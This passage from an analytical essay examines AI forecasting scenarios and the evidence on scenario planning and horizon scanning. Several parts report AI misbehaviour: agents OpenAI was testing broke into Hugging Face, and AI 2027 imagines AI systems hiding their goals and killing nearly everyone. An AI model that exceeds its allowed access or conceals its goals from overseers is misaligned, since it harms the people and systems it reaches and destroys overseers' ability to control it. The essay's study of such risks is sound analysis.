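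R1 was an unremarkable step in capability, because a leading American model had already reached that level. Its low cost was more impressive, though the cost of reaching any given level of AI had been falling quickly for years. Investors' beliefs about Chinese competition and the demand for chips, however, changed sharply. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer, so the crash was a temporary shock under the definition used here, but the spread of strong open models lasted.

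In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved and worked together. The agents' skill fits a trend, since METR's count in August showed a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws. But the consequences changed abruptly, because somewhat weaker agents would have failed and left almost no trace.

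The break-in came a month after the British government published scenarios that dated no sudden break before 2028. In those scenarios, it would count as a minor accident on the way to something larger. But a security official would have had to respond that week, and a good forecast of AI's average capability in 2030 would not have helped.

### *AI 2027* expects a year of upheaval

The strongest charge of exaggeration is against *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading American company early in 2027, speeds up the company's research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. China also steals an important model. The story has one ending in which AI systems that have hidden their goals kill nearly everyone, and another in which people slow AI development and keep control.

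Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace that AI 2027 predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would finish in late 2028.

On other measures the scenario was too cautious. It projected that the largest AI company would have $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic in fact had around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to its own progress is five months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But a doubling of the speed of progress is small compared with the acceleration that *AI 2027* predicts, and most of the upheaval it describes happens in 2027, which hasn't started.

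In 2025 the blogger titotal examined the code of the forecasting model behind the story and found that one of its growth curves reached infinity within a few years, almost regardless of the starting ability. A curve of that shape assumes the take-off that the model is supposed to test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted that people strongly disagree about how sharply the time-horizon trend should bend upwards, and that this choice can lead to vastly different predictions. They began to anchor their forecasts to how much AI speeds up programmers instead of to the time-horizon trend.

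Three months after the previous estimate, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Others reach later dates from similar ideas. An entry in METR's *Notes* describes a model with only eight parameters, built by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, that puts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032.

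The disagreement is about whether AI can keep accelerating its own development. Better AI may speed up research, but each advance may also take more research than the last. If the speed-up is the stronger effect, the acceleration sustains itself; otherwise it may fade. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic, which favours the scenario. However, this evidence covers one company for about a year, and a bottleneck may not be visible until someone reaches it.

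### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the leading alternative, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Work practices, training and laws have to change before organisations can use a new tool well, especially where mistakes are dangerous. So even rapid progress in the laboratory should reach most of the economy slowly.

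The economic record so far fits this view. So does METR's finding, in another note, that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass a popular test. Benchmark scores can therefore rise much faster than useful output.

The argument is weakest where adoption is easy. An AI company can use its newest model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a regulator's approval or for hospital staff to be retrained, and a take-off would begin in such companies. Attackers also adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research still depends on slow experiments and scarce computing power, which returns to the dispute about feedback.

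Slow adoption also doesn't rule out every sudden break. A country could take twenty years to bring AI into its hospitals and still lose its supply of chips in a week. *AI as Normal Technology* gives good reason to doubt that everything will change in a single year, but much weaker reason to leave accidents or wars out of a scenario exercise.

### Why a vivid story is less probable than it feels

Every detail that a writer adds to a story can only lower its probability. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of automating programming by a certain date, and a 50 per cent chance of a take-off within a year after that. The story then gains three details that are likely enough in themselves: a single American company leads (70 per cent), China steals its model (60 per cent) and the AI hides its goals (50 per cent). With each figure assuming the steps before it, the whole story has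 a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0525,

or about 5 per cent. But the details make it feel more likely, because they supply motives and causes. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and gave it the higher probability.

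Readers of *AI 2027* may well make this mistake, but they can also make the opposite one and dismiss take-off because one detail of the story is doubtful. In the example, a take-off of any kind has a 25 per cent chance, five times that of the full story, so doubt about the theft is very little evidence against take-off. The same arithmetic applies to smooth futures. Augmented Growth needs capable AI, successful safety measures, international cooperation and rising wages, and its calm tone doesn't make any of these more certain.

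People also usually give an outcome a higher total probability when someone splits it into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people what share of deaths in the United States had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent.

Scenario exercises can inflate estimates in the same way. An official might put the chance of some sudden AI break by 2030 at 10 per cent, then give 4 per cent each to a take-off, a crash, a chip war, a major accident and a ban. Together, these imply a 20 per cent chance of a break if only one of them can happen, or about 18 per cent if they are independent. Asking about each type of break separately has roughly doubled the official's estimate without any new evidence.

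The larger estimate may still be more accurate. The true share of natural deaths was about 92 per cent, so splitting the question improved people's estimates by reminding them of causes they had overlooked. A list of possible breaks could correct neglect or cause undue alarm, depending on how often breaks really happen, which nobody knows for AI.

### Losing influence without a break

Some researchers think the serious danger is gradual, in which case exercises full of sudden crises would prepare people for the wrong problem. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and then criticises two such accounts. In the first, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence as AI replaces them at work, shapes their culture and runs more of the state. Even if no AI seized power, institutions could slowly stop serving human interests because they would no longer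 depend on people.

In the second, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock and collapses. Most of this path is gradual, but it ends in a break. Planners could use both accounts, but neither gives them an obvious point at which to call an emergency meeting.

Jedlička replies that people would notice and fight back. In both accounts, feedback only makes the risks worse, and society moves towards disaster with little opposition. Jedlička expects protest movements and counter-movements, countries that diverge, and people who resist a technology because someone is pushing it on them. The belief that superintelligence is near could also cause a political upheaval before any such system exists, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.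 Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

Arithmetic gives the reply some support. If each year brought a 10 per cent chance of a social conflict large enough to change AI's course, the probability of twenty years without one would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A long gradual scenario is also a conjunction, because it requires every year to be quiet. The reply also applies to the political upheaval missing from the British scenarios.

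But Jedlička doesn't estimate the 10 per cent or any other rate, and uses history as illustration rather than proof. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the probability of twenty smooth years would be 82 per cent. Opposition can also keep change gradual. Governments and courts made cars safer through decades of small corrections, without the public having to abandon them.

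## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Experiments show that scenario planning can change people's judgements and help them abandon a strategy that no longer works. None of the studies below shows that it left an organisation better prepared for a real break.

The European Environment Agency's 2009 review of 52 works found "little compelling evidence" for the larger claims about scenario planning. The few studies that evaluated scenarios generally judged them useful, but only a handful tested the claims in a laboratory, and fewer still in a working organisation. Much of the other evidence consists of case studies. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* describes a literature full of apparent success stories that are very weak as science. Companies that used scenarios and prospered might have prospered anyway, and those whose scenario projects failed have little reason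 to publicise it.

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Planners who are too confident in one forecast leave little room for a break, so early researchers tested whether scenarios reduce confidence. Two experiments reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities related to strategic issues they chose themselves, such as a profit margin or market share. As noted earlier, the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social conditions over five decades, including Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

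In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest two explanations. Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the question for longer. The students also knew more about their chosen issues than undergraduates know about the world's population in fifty years.

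The measures also differ. A student could widen a forecast of market share from 10–15 per cent to 5–25 per cent and feel more certain that the answer lay inside the new range. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, and nobody can tell until the outcome is known, which for Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts will be in the 2040s.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested a different weakness, framing bias, in which people choose differently depending on how the same options are described, for example as saving 200 of 600 jobs or as losing 400. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, which is a useful comparison because an agency that doesn't use scenarios will usually plan in some other way. However, the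 students rated their own decisions, so the second result may partly reflect how much they enjoyed the exercise. Reducing framing bias also does little to help someone facing a break that nobody has described.

### Experts changed their minds about projects

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make such decisions for a living, in three workshops at American transport agencies. Shippers, carriers, officials and other invited experts judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment and how certain they were. Each group then read and discussed one scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, and the experts answered the same questions again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and the other groups' verdicts, and answered a third time.

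Between the first and last questionnaires, 55 per cent of judgements changed at a state transport department and 69 per cent at an ocean port. Yet average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because confidence increased in some judgements and decreased in others.

The share of changed judgements probably overstates the effect of the scenarios. There was no control group, and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The port also measured confidence on a seven-point scale, which picks up more small changes than the state department's four-point scale.

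The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the port's experts worked with one scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments that suited it became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. Random variation would not produce this pattern, but a wish to be consistent might have strengthened it, because the experts had just shown their groups what they thought by placing poker chips on a shared voting sheet.

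If people come to favour whatever suits the scenario they are given, several scenarios without a sudden break could make them more attached to plans that a break would ruin. Phadnis and colleagues didn't test this, but if it's true, leaving out a break can do harm.

People who were already certain were also the least likely to change their judgements. At the port, 37 per cent of the judgements experts made with complete certainty changed after one scenario, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since someone at the top can't become more confident.

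The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. The least flexible strategy's share of choices fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the second most flexible strategy's share nearly doubled, to 23 per cent. This is encouraging, because flexible plans can help even with a break that no scenario included. But the result is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent when they came from only 27 people.

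Thinking about the future can also make people commit sooner. For *Design-Based and Theory-Based Approaches to Strategic Decisions*, Gambardella and Messinese ran a randomised trial with 308 early-stage entrepreneurs and followed them for about a year and a half. One group learned to design and shape future scenarios, another learned to test theories about them, and a third was the control. Both kinds of training raised commitment rates and reduced how much information the entrepreneurs needed before deciding. This is compatible with the finding about officials, because entrepreneurs who set out to create a particular future have less reason to stay flexible than officials who prepare for several. Together, the findings suggest that the effect of scenarios depends on what people use them for.

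### When the old strategy stops working

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, came closest to testing how people respond to a break. Strategic persistence is the tendency to stick with a strategy because it worked before. In their laboratory experiment, people played a business simulation over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Players who did a scenario exercise, in which they imagined different futures for their industry, were more likely to switch to the winning strategy.

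This outcome is more useful than confidence or framing because it concerns what people did after their situation changed. Healey and Hodgkinson's experiment is therefore some evidence that scenarios can reduce inaction, in which people discuss a break but then change nothing.

The scenarios worked indirectly, by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, which led them to switch. So managers may need to believe in an alternative as well as see that their current plan could fail. Besides clinging to the old strategy, managers who are stuck may put off the decision or pass it to someone else, according to *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*.

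A simple calculation shows how imagining a change in advance could speed up the response. Suppose a manager expects a bad quarter 20 per cent of the time while a strategy works, and 80 per cent of the time once it has stopped working. Each bad quarter then multiplies the odds that the strategy has failed by 80/20, or four. A manager who starts with a 1 per cent suspicion needs four bad quarters in a row before failure seems more likely than not:

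(1/99) × 4⁴ ≈ 2.6, or a probability of 72 per cent.

If a scenario exercise had raised the initial suspicion to 10 per cent, two bad quarters would be enough:

(1/9) × 4² ≈ 1.8, or a probability of 64 per cent.

A manager who drops a strategy after two bad quarters in a row reacts six months sooner than one who waits for four, but will also give up on good strategies more often. If a working strategy has a 20 per cent chance of a bad quarter, and each quarter is independent, the chance that any two successive quarters are both bad is 4 per cent. For four successive quarters, it is 0.16 per cent.

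A game that players can win only by changing strategy doesn't measure how often the exercise leads people to change strategy needlessly. Anything that made players more inclined to change strategy would have improved their results, whether or not it improved their judgement. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same exercise on players whose old strategy still works. A few false alarms may be acceptable to planners who worry about a catastrophic break, but may not be to a department that reorganises itself after every disappointing quarter.

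Healey and Hodgkinson also found that the exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. This is discouraging because organisations that have thrived under present conditions often have the most to lose when those conditions change. For example, a forecasting team that has correctly extrapolated AI progress for five years has good reason to dismiss the first result that doesn't fit, so it might be slow to recognise a real break.

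Changing strategy is also much easier in a game. A player can do it in one move, whereas a ministry may have to persuade a minister, rewrite a budget and break a contract. Players also use their scenarios soon after thinking about them, while officials might attend a workshop three years before the event. Phadnis and colleagues list the duration of the effect as an open research question.

### NASA's leaders rejected a future that arrived

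González and Heracleous describe a case of strategic persistence at NASA. Their paper is one of four in a 2026 special issue of *California Management Review*, which *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces and summarises.

In 2005 the new director of the Johnson Space Center, NASA's base for human spaceflight, asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the traditional assumptions. In 2020 the private company SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the International Space Station.

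The scenario team had therefore included an important change that the leaders would have left out. González and Heracleous also credit the exercise with a slower effect. Discussion at the retreat and afterwards began to turn towards the integrator idea, and the centre later formed alliances with industry and created the post of chief technologist.

It is hard to know how much the scenarios contributed. The researcher who led the study had spent more than three decades at NASA, so the account is detailed but reflects an insider's perspective. Once private companies had shown they could build working spacecraft, the centre might have sought partners even without the scenarios.

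In another of the four papers, Wade and colleagues examined public reports from 24 large Australian companies on how they used climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some reported concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management. The others may have made changes they didn't disclose, but the study shows that an organisation can produce scenarios regularly without any visible effect on its plans.

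The other two papers propose ways to improve scenario planning but don't test whether it works. The special issue's six editors, who include Phadnis and Schoemaker, refer to the method's "proven advantages" but also call for better ways to measure its effects, which fits the evidence better.

### Companies that use scenarios may simply be better run

The European Environment Agency's review found only one empirical study that measured how scenarios affect an organisation's performance. In 2001 Phelps and colleagues looked at two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that firms using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital.

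Phadnis and colleagues object that stronger firms may be more likely to use scenarios in the first place. Good management could produce the whole correlation, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an industry has 100 well-run firms that earn a 12 per cent return and 100 badly run firms that earn 6 per cent. Scenarios have no effect on anyone's return, but 60 of the well-run firms use them and only 20 of the badly run ones do. The average returns are then

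- users: (60 × 12 + 20 × 6) / 80 = 10.5 per cent
- non-users: (40 × 12 + 80 × 6) / 120 = 8 per cent.

Users of scenario planning earn 2.5 percentage points more, although the scenarios did not cause the difference. Profit is also a poor measure of preparation for a break. In a decade without a break, a firm that spends money on spare capacity will look worse than a rival that doesn't, and an industry may go decades without the break that would show which firm was right.

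A better test would be to return to organisations some time after a scenario exercise and check how well their strategies had worked. The European Environment Agency found no study that had done this thoroughly.

### Scenarios written during a break

The Covid-19 pandemic was a real sudden break for scenario writers to work on. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, collected 213 scenarios, nearly all from the first half of 2020, and had two independent raters classify them. Consultants, journalists and other outsiders with no direct link to the people affected wrote 77 per cent of them. Decision-makers took part in only 25 scenarios, from five publications. About three-quarters of the 213 were simple snapshots, often no more than a paragraph or a few bullet points.

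Most organisations did not revisit their scenarios as the pandemic developed, which was a serious weakness in a crisis where the facts changed every week. Five did, but one of those, the consultancy PwC, updated its data in June and reprinted both of its May scenarios word for word.

Only 16 of the 43 publications, or 37 per cent, suggested any action. Crawford and Wright give a much lower figure, 7.5 per cent, because they divide the number of publications by the number of scenarios. Some of the advice was detailed. For example, Minnesota's health department told schools how to mark out distances in waiting areas and how to identify pupils at high risk.

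Crawford and Wright could not find out whether any of these scenarios changed what people did. They judged quality by features that scenario experts recommend, such as involving the people affected, so a crude scenario from a consultant may have helped someone more than a careful one. The sample also favours published work. A good scenario that a hospital wrote for its own managers in March 2020 could have been left out because the hospital had more urgent work than publishing it.

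### Nobody has measured preparedness directly

Researchers have mostly measured what happens in people's heads during or soon after an exercise:

| Outcome | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Two student experiments and two expert workshops | Conflicting among students, no overall change among experts |
| Framing bias | Meissner and Wulf's experiment | Less bias |
| Preference for flexible plans | One expert workshop without a control group | Stronger preference |
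| Willingness to switch strategy | Healey and Hodgkinson's simulation | More switching, but less effect after great success |
| Profit | Two British industries | Higher among users, cause unknown |
| Speed and quality of response to a real break | None of these studies | Unknown |

In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) tried to get closer to preparedness by asking about agility, an organisation's ability to respond quickly to change. They ran scenario projects of about four months in four organisations. The 42 participants rated their organisation's agility before the first workshop and after the last, and the ratings did not change significantly. The confidence intervals allow for a shift of at most about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 6, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect on participants'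 opinions.

But opinion may be a poor guide to agility. An organisation could become faster without its staff noticing, or staff could lower their ratings because the exercise had shown them how slow they were. The second questionnaire also came at the end of the last workshop, before staff could apply what they had learned. The result is evidence against scenarios quickly making people feel more agile, but it does not show whether scenarios make an organisation respond faster.

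Other research measures changes in how people make decisions, but not whether those decisions are better. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, studied four companies and found that participants moved towards a more intuitive style. Intuition could help in a fast crisis that resembles something they have seen before, but in an unfamiliar crisis it could lead them back to business as usual.

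Nearly all of this evidence concerns participants in an exercise. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) explicitly excludes managers who only read a report of someone else's scenarios. Yet most officials will probably encounter the British AI scenarios, for example, as a published document. Even the encouraging results on flexibility and switching may not apply to them unless their departments also set aside time to work through what they would do.

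## Can scanning for weak signals give warning of a break?

An organisation that left a break out of its scenarios could still be ready for it if someone noticed the early signs. Horizon scanning, the organised search for such signs, can improve the odds of noticing a break, but when breaks are rare, most alarms will be false. Scanning is therefore a better basis for modest precautions than for drastic ones.

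### Ansoff's case for acting on vague information

A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a possible large change. The strategist Igor Ansoff brought the idea into management after the oil crisis of 1973. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms the crisis surprised had modern forecasting and planning systems. People had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of such systems.

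Ansoff saw a dilemma. If a firm waits until it knows enough to make a proper plan, crises will keep surprising it, but if it acts on vague information, it can't plan in any detail. The proposed solution was a graduated response, in which the firm does a little at first and more as the sign becomes clearer. Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, explain that Ansoff measured a signal's strength by how much the manager knows, on a scale of five levels. The table applies the levels to a loss of chip supplies, with illustrative examples and responses:

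| Level | What a ministry knows | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something could disrupt the supply of AI | Watch more closely |
| 2 | The likely source is a conflict over Taiwan | Find out which services depend on new chips |
| 3 | Deliveries could stop for months, perhaps within a year | Reduce that dependence and keep budgets flexible |
| 4 | Stockpiling and rationing would both help | Prepare detailed plans |
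| 5 | The likely results of each option | Carry out the best plan |

Weak signals belong to the first two levels. Ansoff worried more that managers would wait too long to look for more information than that they would miss the signals.

The scheme assumes there is time to climb the levels. *Contextualising weak signals* (Ahlqvist and Uotila, 2020) criticises weak-signal theory for treating change as linear, with each issue growing from an embryo into a full-blown trend. That assumption is a serious problem when planning for breaks, because a blockade could take a ministry from level 1 to level 3 overnight. The cheap early steps would still help, since a ministry that already knew which services needed new chips could start rationing sooner.

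### How a scanning team works

In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire divide scanning into three phases. Scanners first collect material from news, company reports, surveys and experts, often using software. They then assess what the signs could mean for the organisation and discard most of them. Finally, they pass the rest to senior people, who may change a policy or ask for more work. The team then starts again, because its knowledge goes out of date.

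In a well-known annual scan, a panel of scientists, policymakers and practitioners picks 15 emerging conservation issues, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues for Global Conservation in 2019* looked for topics that could have major effects but that few conservationists knew about, such as the release of mercury from thawing permafrost. Requiring topics to be little known keeps the scan from becoming a list of familiar priorities.

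A useful signal can get lost at any stage. More sources produce more possible signals, but the team has no more attention to give them. Rowe and colleagues add that scanners tend to be junior and may not know what their senior managers worry about. Ansoff later described three filters that a signal must pass through before it affects a decision: the methods a firm uses to look, the mindset its managers have formed from past experience, and the power of senior people to keep unwelcome news out of decisions. Buying more data helps only with the first filter.

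### Pearl Harbor had plenty of warning signs

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of missed warnings. American officials had many signs that war was close before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. According to the Hoover Institution, Washington learned on 3 December that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes, and on 6 December the FBI saw consulate staff in Honolulu burning papers.

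Wohlstetter argued that officials could not easily tell the true signs from the "noise" of conflicting information. According to the publisher's summary of *Pearl Harbor* (Stanford University Press), several agencies each held pieces of the relevant information. Bureaucracy delayed some pieces, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them.

Much of the noise was also accurate. The History News Network notes that other warnings concerned the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the first two, so officials who took those warnings seriously were right to expect war and missed only the attack on Hawaii. A sign helps people choose between possibilities only if it is more likely under one than under the others. Diplomats would burn their papers before a war wherever it started, so the smoke in Honolulu was strong evidence of war but weak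 evidence about the target. An American destroyer identified a Japanese submarine at the harbour, but only hours before the attack.

Stories about missed signals are weak evidence that scanning works, because people identify the signals after they know the outcome. Investigators could dismiss the Panama warnings as noise only once they knew that Japan had attacked Hawaii. If Japan had bombed the canal instead, historians would have found clear warnings of that attack. Scanning may still be useful, and a team can test it by recording its signs and probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

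In *Pearl Harbor*, a declassified CIA article, Northridge gives a rival explanation that emphasises national stereotypes and wishful thinking among intelligence officers. If these were the main problem, a more realistic view of Japan would have helped more than better sorting of the evidence.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a break has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. A scanning team raises an alarm before 80 per cent of breaks, but also in 10 per cent of quiet years. Over 1,000 such years, we would expect:

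| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Quiet year | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms come before a break, so the chance of a break after an alarm is about 14 per cent. The team's alarms are still useful, because that chance is seven times what it was before the alarm, and when the team raises no alarm the chance drops to under half a per cent. But quiet years are so common that even a modest error rate produces most of the alarms. If the team raised alarms in 30 per cent of quiet years, the chance of a break after an alarm would fall to 5 per cent.

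An official who served for 30 years would see about three false alarms and probably no true ones, and could understandably stop listening. According to the Hoover Institution, false alarms before Pearl Harbor had desensitised officials to warnings.

Acting on a 14 per cent chance can still make sense. Say a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the break came that year. After an alarm, its expected benefit is £14 million, so it is worth buying. Without any scanning, the expected benefit is £2 million, and the ministry should keep its money. Buying the precaution only after alarms yields an average gain of

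0.016 × £100 million − 0.114 × £10 million = £0.46 million a year.

A scanning team that cost more than £460,000 a year would need to inform other decisions as well to pay for itself.

A precaution is worth buying when the damage it would prevent in a break is greater than its cost divided by the probability of the break. The damage must therefore be more than about 7 times the cost after an alarm, 50 times without scanning, and 220 times after a year without an alarm. Scanning helps only with precautions that fall between 7 and 220 times, because those below that range are never worth buying and those above it are worth buying every year.

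If a second team with the same accuracy independently raises an alarm too, the probability of a break rises to 57 per cent. A ministry could therefore follow Ansoff's graduated response, taking cheap precautions after one alarm and expensive ones after two. But only 64 per cent of breaks would set off both alarms, and two teams that read the same newsletters aren't independent.

Waiting for confirmation also takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who has seen some signals of an attack and must choose between alerting a decision-maker and waiting to learn more. In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people hold back until they have no doubt that the crisis is real, and by then they have usually missed their chance to act (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic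 Surprise*, 2018).

### Few studies check what scanning achieves

The 80 and 10 per cent in the example are assumptions, and the research offers little help in replacing them with real figures. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a literature review, finds that the concept is unclear and that there is too little research on how to analyse the signals. Rowe and colleagues found 22 studies that suggested or illustrated combining scanning with scenarios. Ten were case studies, and only six of the 22 gave any detail on how to identify a weak signal.

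Conservation provides some evidence that researchers can largely neglect an issue even after experts have publicly named it. In 2008 a group of scientists listed 100 priority questions for protecting biodiversity. Almost a decade later, nobody had published a study of researchers' progress on them. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues used a questionnaire and a literature review to assess each question's relevance and the effort devoted to it. They found that few review papers had covered some of the questions people considered highly relevant, including some about freshwater ecosystems and the effects of conservation projects. However, the list was not a horizon scan, and review papers are a rough measure of effort.

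To check a scan's accuracy, reviewers would need a list of the important developments it missed as well as the issues it named. Suppose that five of a scan's 15 issues turn out to matter within ten years, and that 50 important developments take place in the field over that time. A third of the scan's issues mattered, but it included only a tenth of the important developments. Reviewers who follow up only the named issues can't calculate the second figure. They may also count a success as a false alarm, for example if an early warning leads regulators to ban a harmful chemical before it does much damage.

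### Using scenarios to decide where to look

Rowe and colleagues propose focusing scanning by working backwards from extreme outcomes. An organisation lists its objectives and imagines doing extremely well or extremely badly on each. It then works out chains of events that could lead to each outcome, looks for alternative chains, and asks whether the outcome could be even more extreme. The earliest event in each chain becomes a "flag" for the scanners to watch.

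They tried this with a British university in 2017. One extreme outcome they considered was a large financial loss. In one imagined chain of events leading to it, deadlock over leaving the European Union brought down the government, Labour won the election and abolished tuition fees, and public funding failed to make up the difference. The participants realised that some universities could go bankrupt, which was worse than the outcome they had started with. The warning signs included a worsening deadlock and a lost by-election.

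The deadlock worsened and there was an early election in 2019, but the Conservatives won it and the fees stayed. The flag was right about political upheaval but was a false alarm about fees. It was still reasonable to raise, since lobbying Labour in advance would have been cheap. But the case shows that the first event in a long chain is weak evidence that the last one will happen.

Another example from Rowe and colleagues is weaker evidence. In 2007 the managers of a British bank's mortgage division were considering loans that parents could pass on to their children, because they took rising house prices for granted. Rowe and colleagues argue that the method would have led the managers to imagine a collapse in prices and to watch for borrowers who couldn't pay. This is plausible, but Rowe and colleagues already knew about the crash when they chose the example.

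People scanning for a list of flags may also stop noticing anything else. Rowe and colleagues cite the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's concern that scenarios encourage managers to wait for events they have already imagined. A team that took its flags from the current British AI scenarios would look for signs of take-off and a market correction. It would have no particular reason to look for signs of a complete halt in AI progress or a sudden loss of access to American models, because no scenario includes them. Scanning would then have the same gaps as the scenarios, while making officials more confident in those scenarios.

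Working backwards from objectives reduces this risk, because a department can ask what would leave it without AI services for six months, whether or not a published scenario mentions that cause. Rowe and colleagues also suggest asking knowledgeable outsiders to rate the same factors as the staff. If outsiders consider a factor much more important and uncertain than staff do, the organisation may have a blind spot. Neither remedy helps with a break that has left no trace yet. For such breaks, Rowe and colleagues recommend limiting the damage that any event could do.

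### What AI indicators would show before a take-off

In their April 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose monitoring that can detect discontinuities instead of only extrapolating trends. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Their own table of indicators supports this warning. In it, they rated AI models well below expert level on FrontierMath, but the best score reached 94 per cent by September. They also described models as having limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three months after the report.

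They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and suggest that planners who expect slow progress reassess once AI substantially automates more than half of that research. AI companies could track the share of code that AI writes, the number and length of experiments it runs, its error rates and the kinds of problems researchers delegate to it.

The share of research work that is automated can mislead as a measure of speed. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and twenty times at 95 per cent, so the last few percentage points matter most. The real gains would probably be smaller, because experiments also need time and computing power. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need more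 automation just to maintain the current pace. A rising share is therefore an early sign of a break, but it could also precede ordinary progress.

Their other trigger, the several-week software project, would be hard to confirm. Even two working weeks are about 80 hours, far longer than METR's time-horizon tests can reliably measure. Officials would have to rely on evidence from real projects and would probably argue over how much help the AI had received.

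Companies already publish some evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported substantial productivity gains in programming and machine learning research, though people still chose the research strategy. Such reports need outside checks because companies have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced developers were 19 per cent slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025. Those tools are now obsolete, but the result is a reason to measure productivity rather than assume it.

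Anthropic's safety threshold, described earlier, is based on the pace of progress instead of the share of work that is automated. Pace is closer to what people care about, but a change in it takes longer to detect. Suppose measurements have a margin of error equal to three months of progress at the old rate. If progress doubles in speed, the gain over the old trend takes three months to exceed that margin. If progress becomes five times as fast, this takes about three weeks, but a company that tests a new model every two months may have no new result by then.

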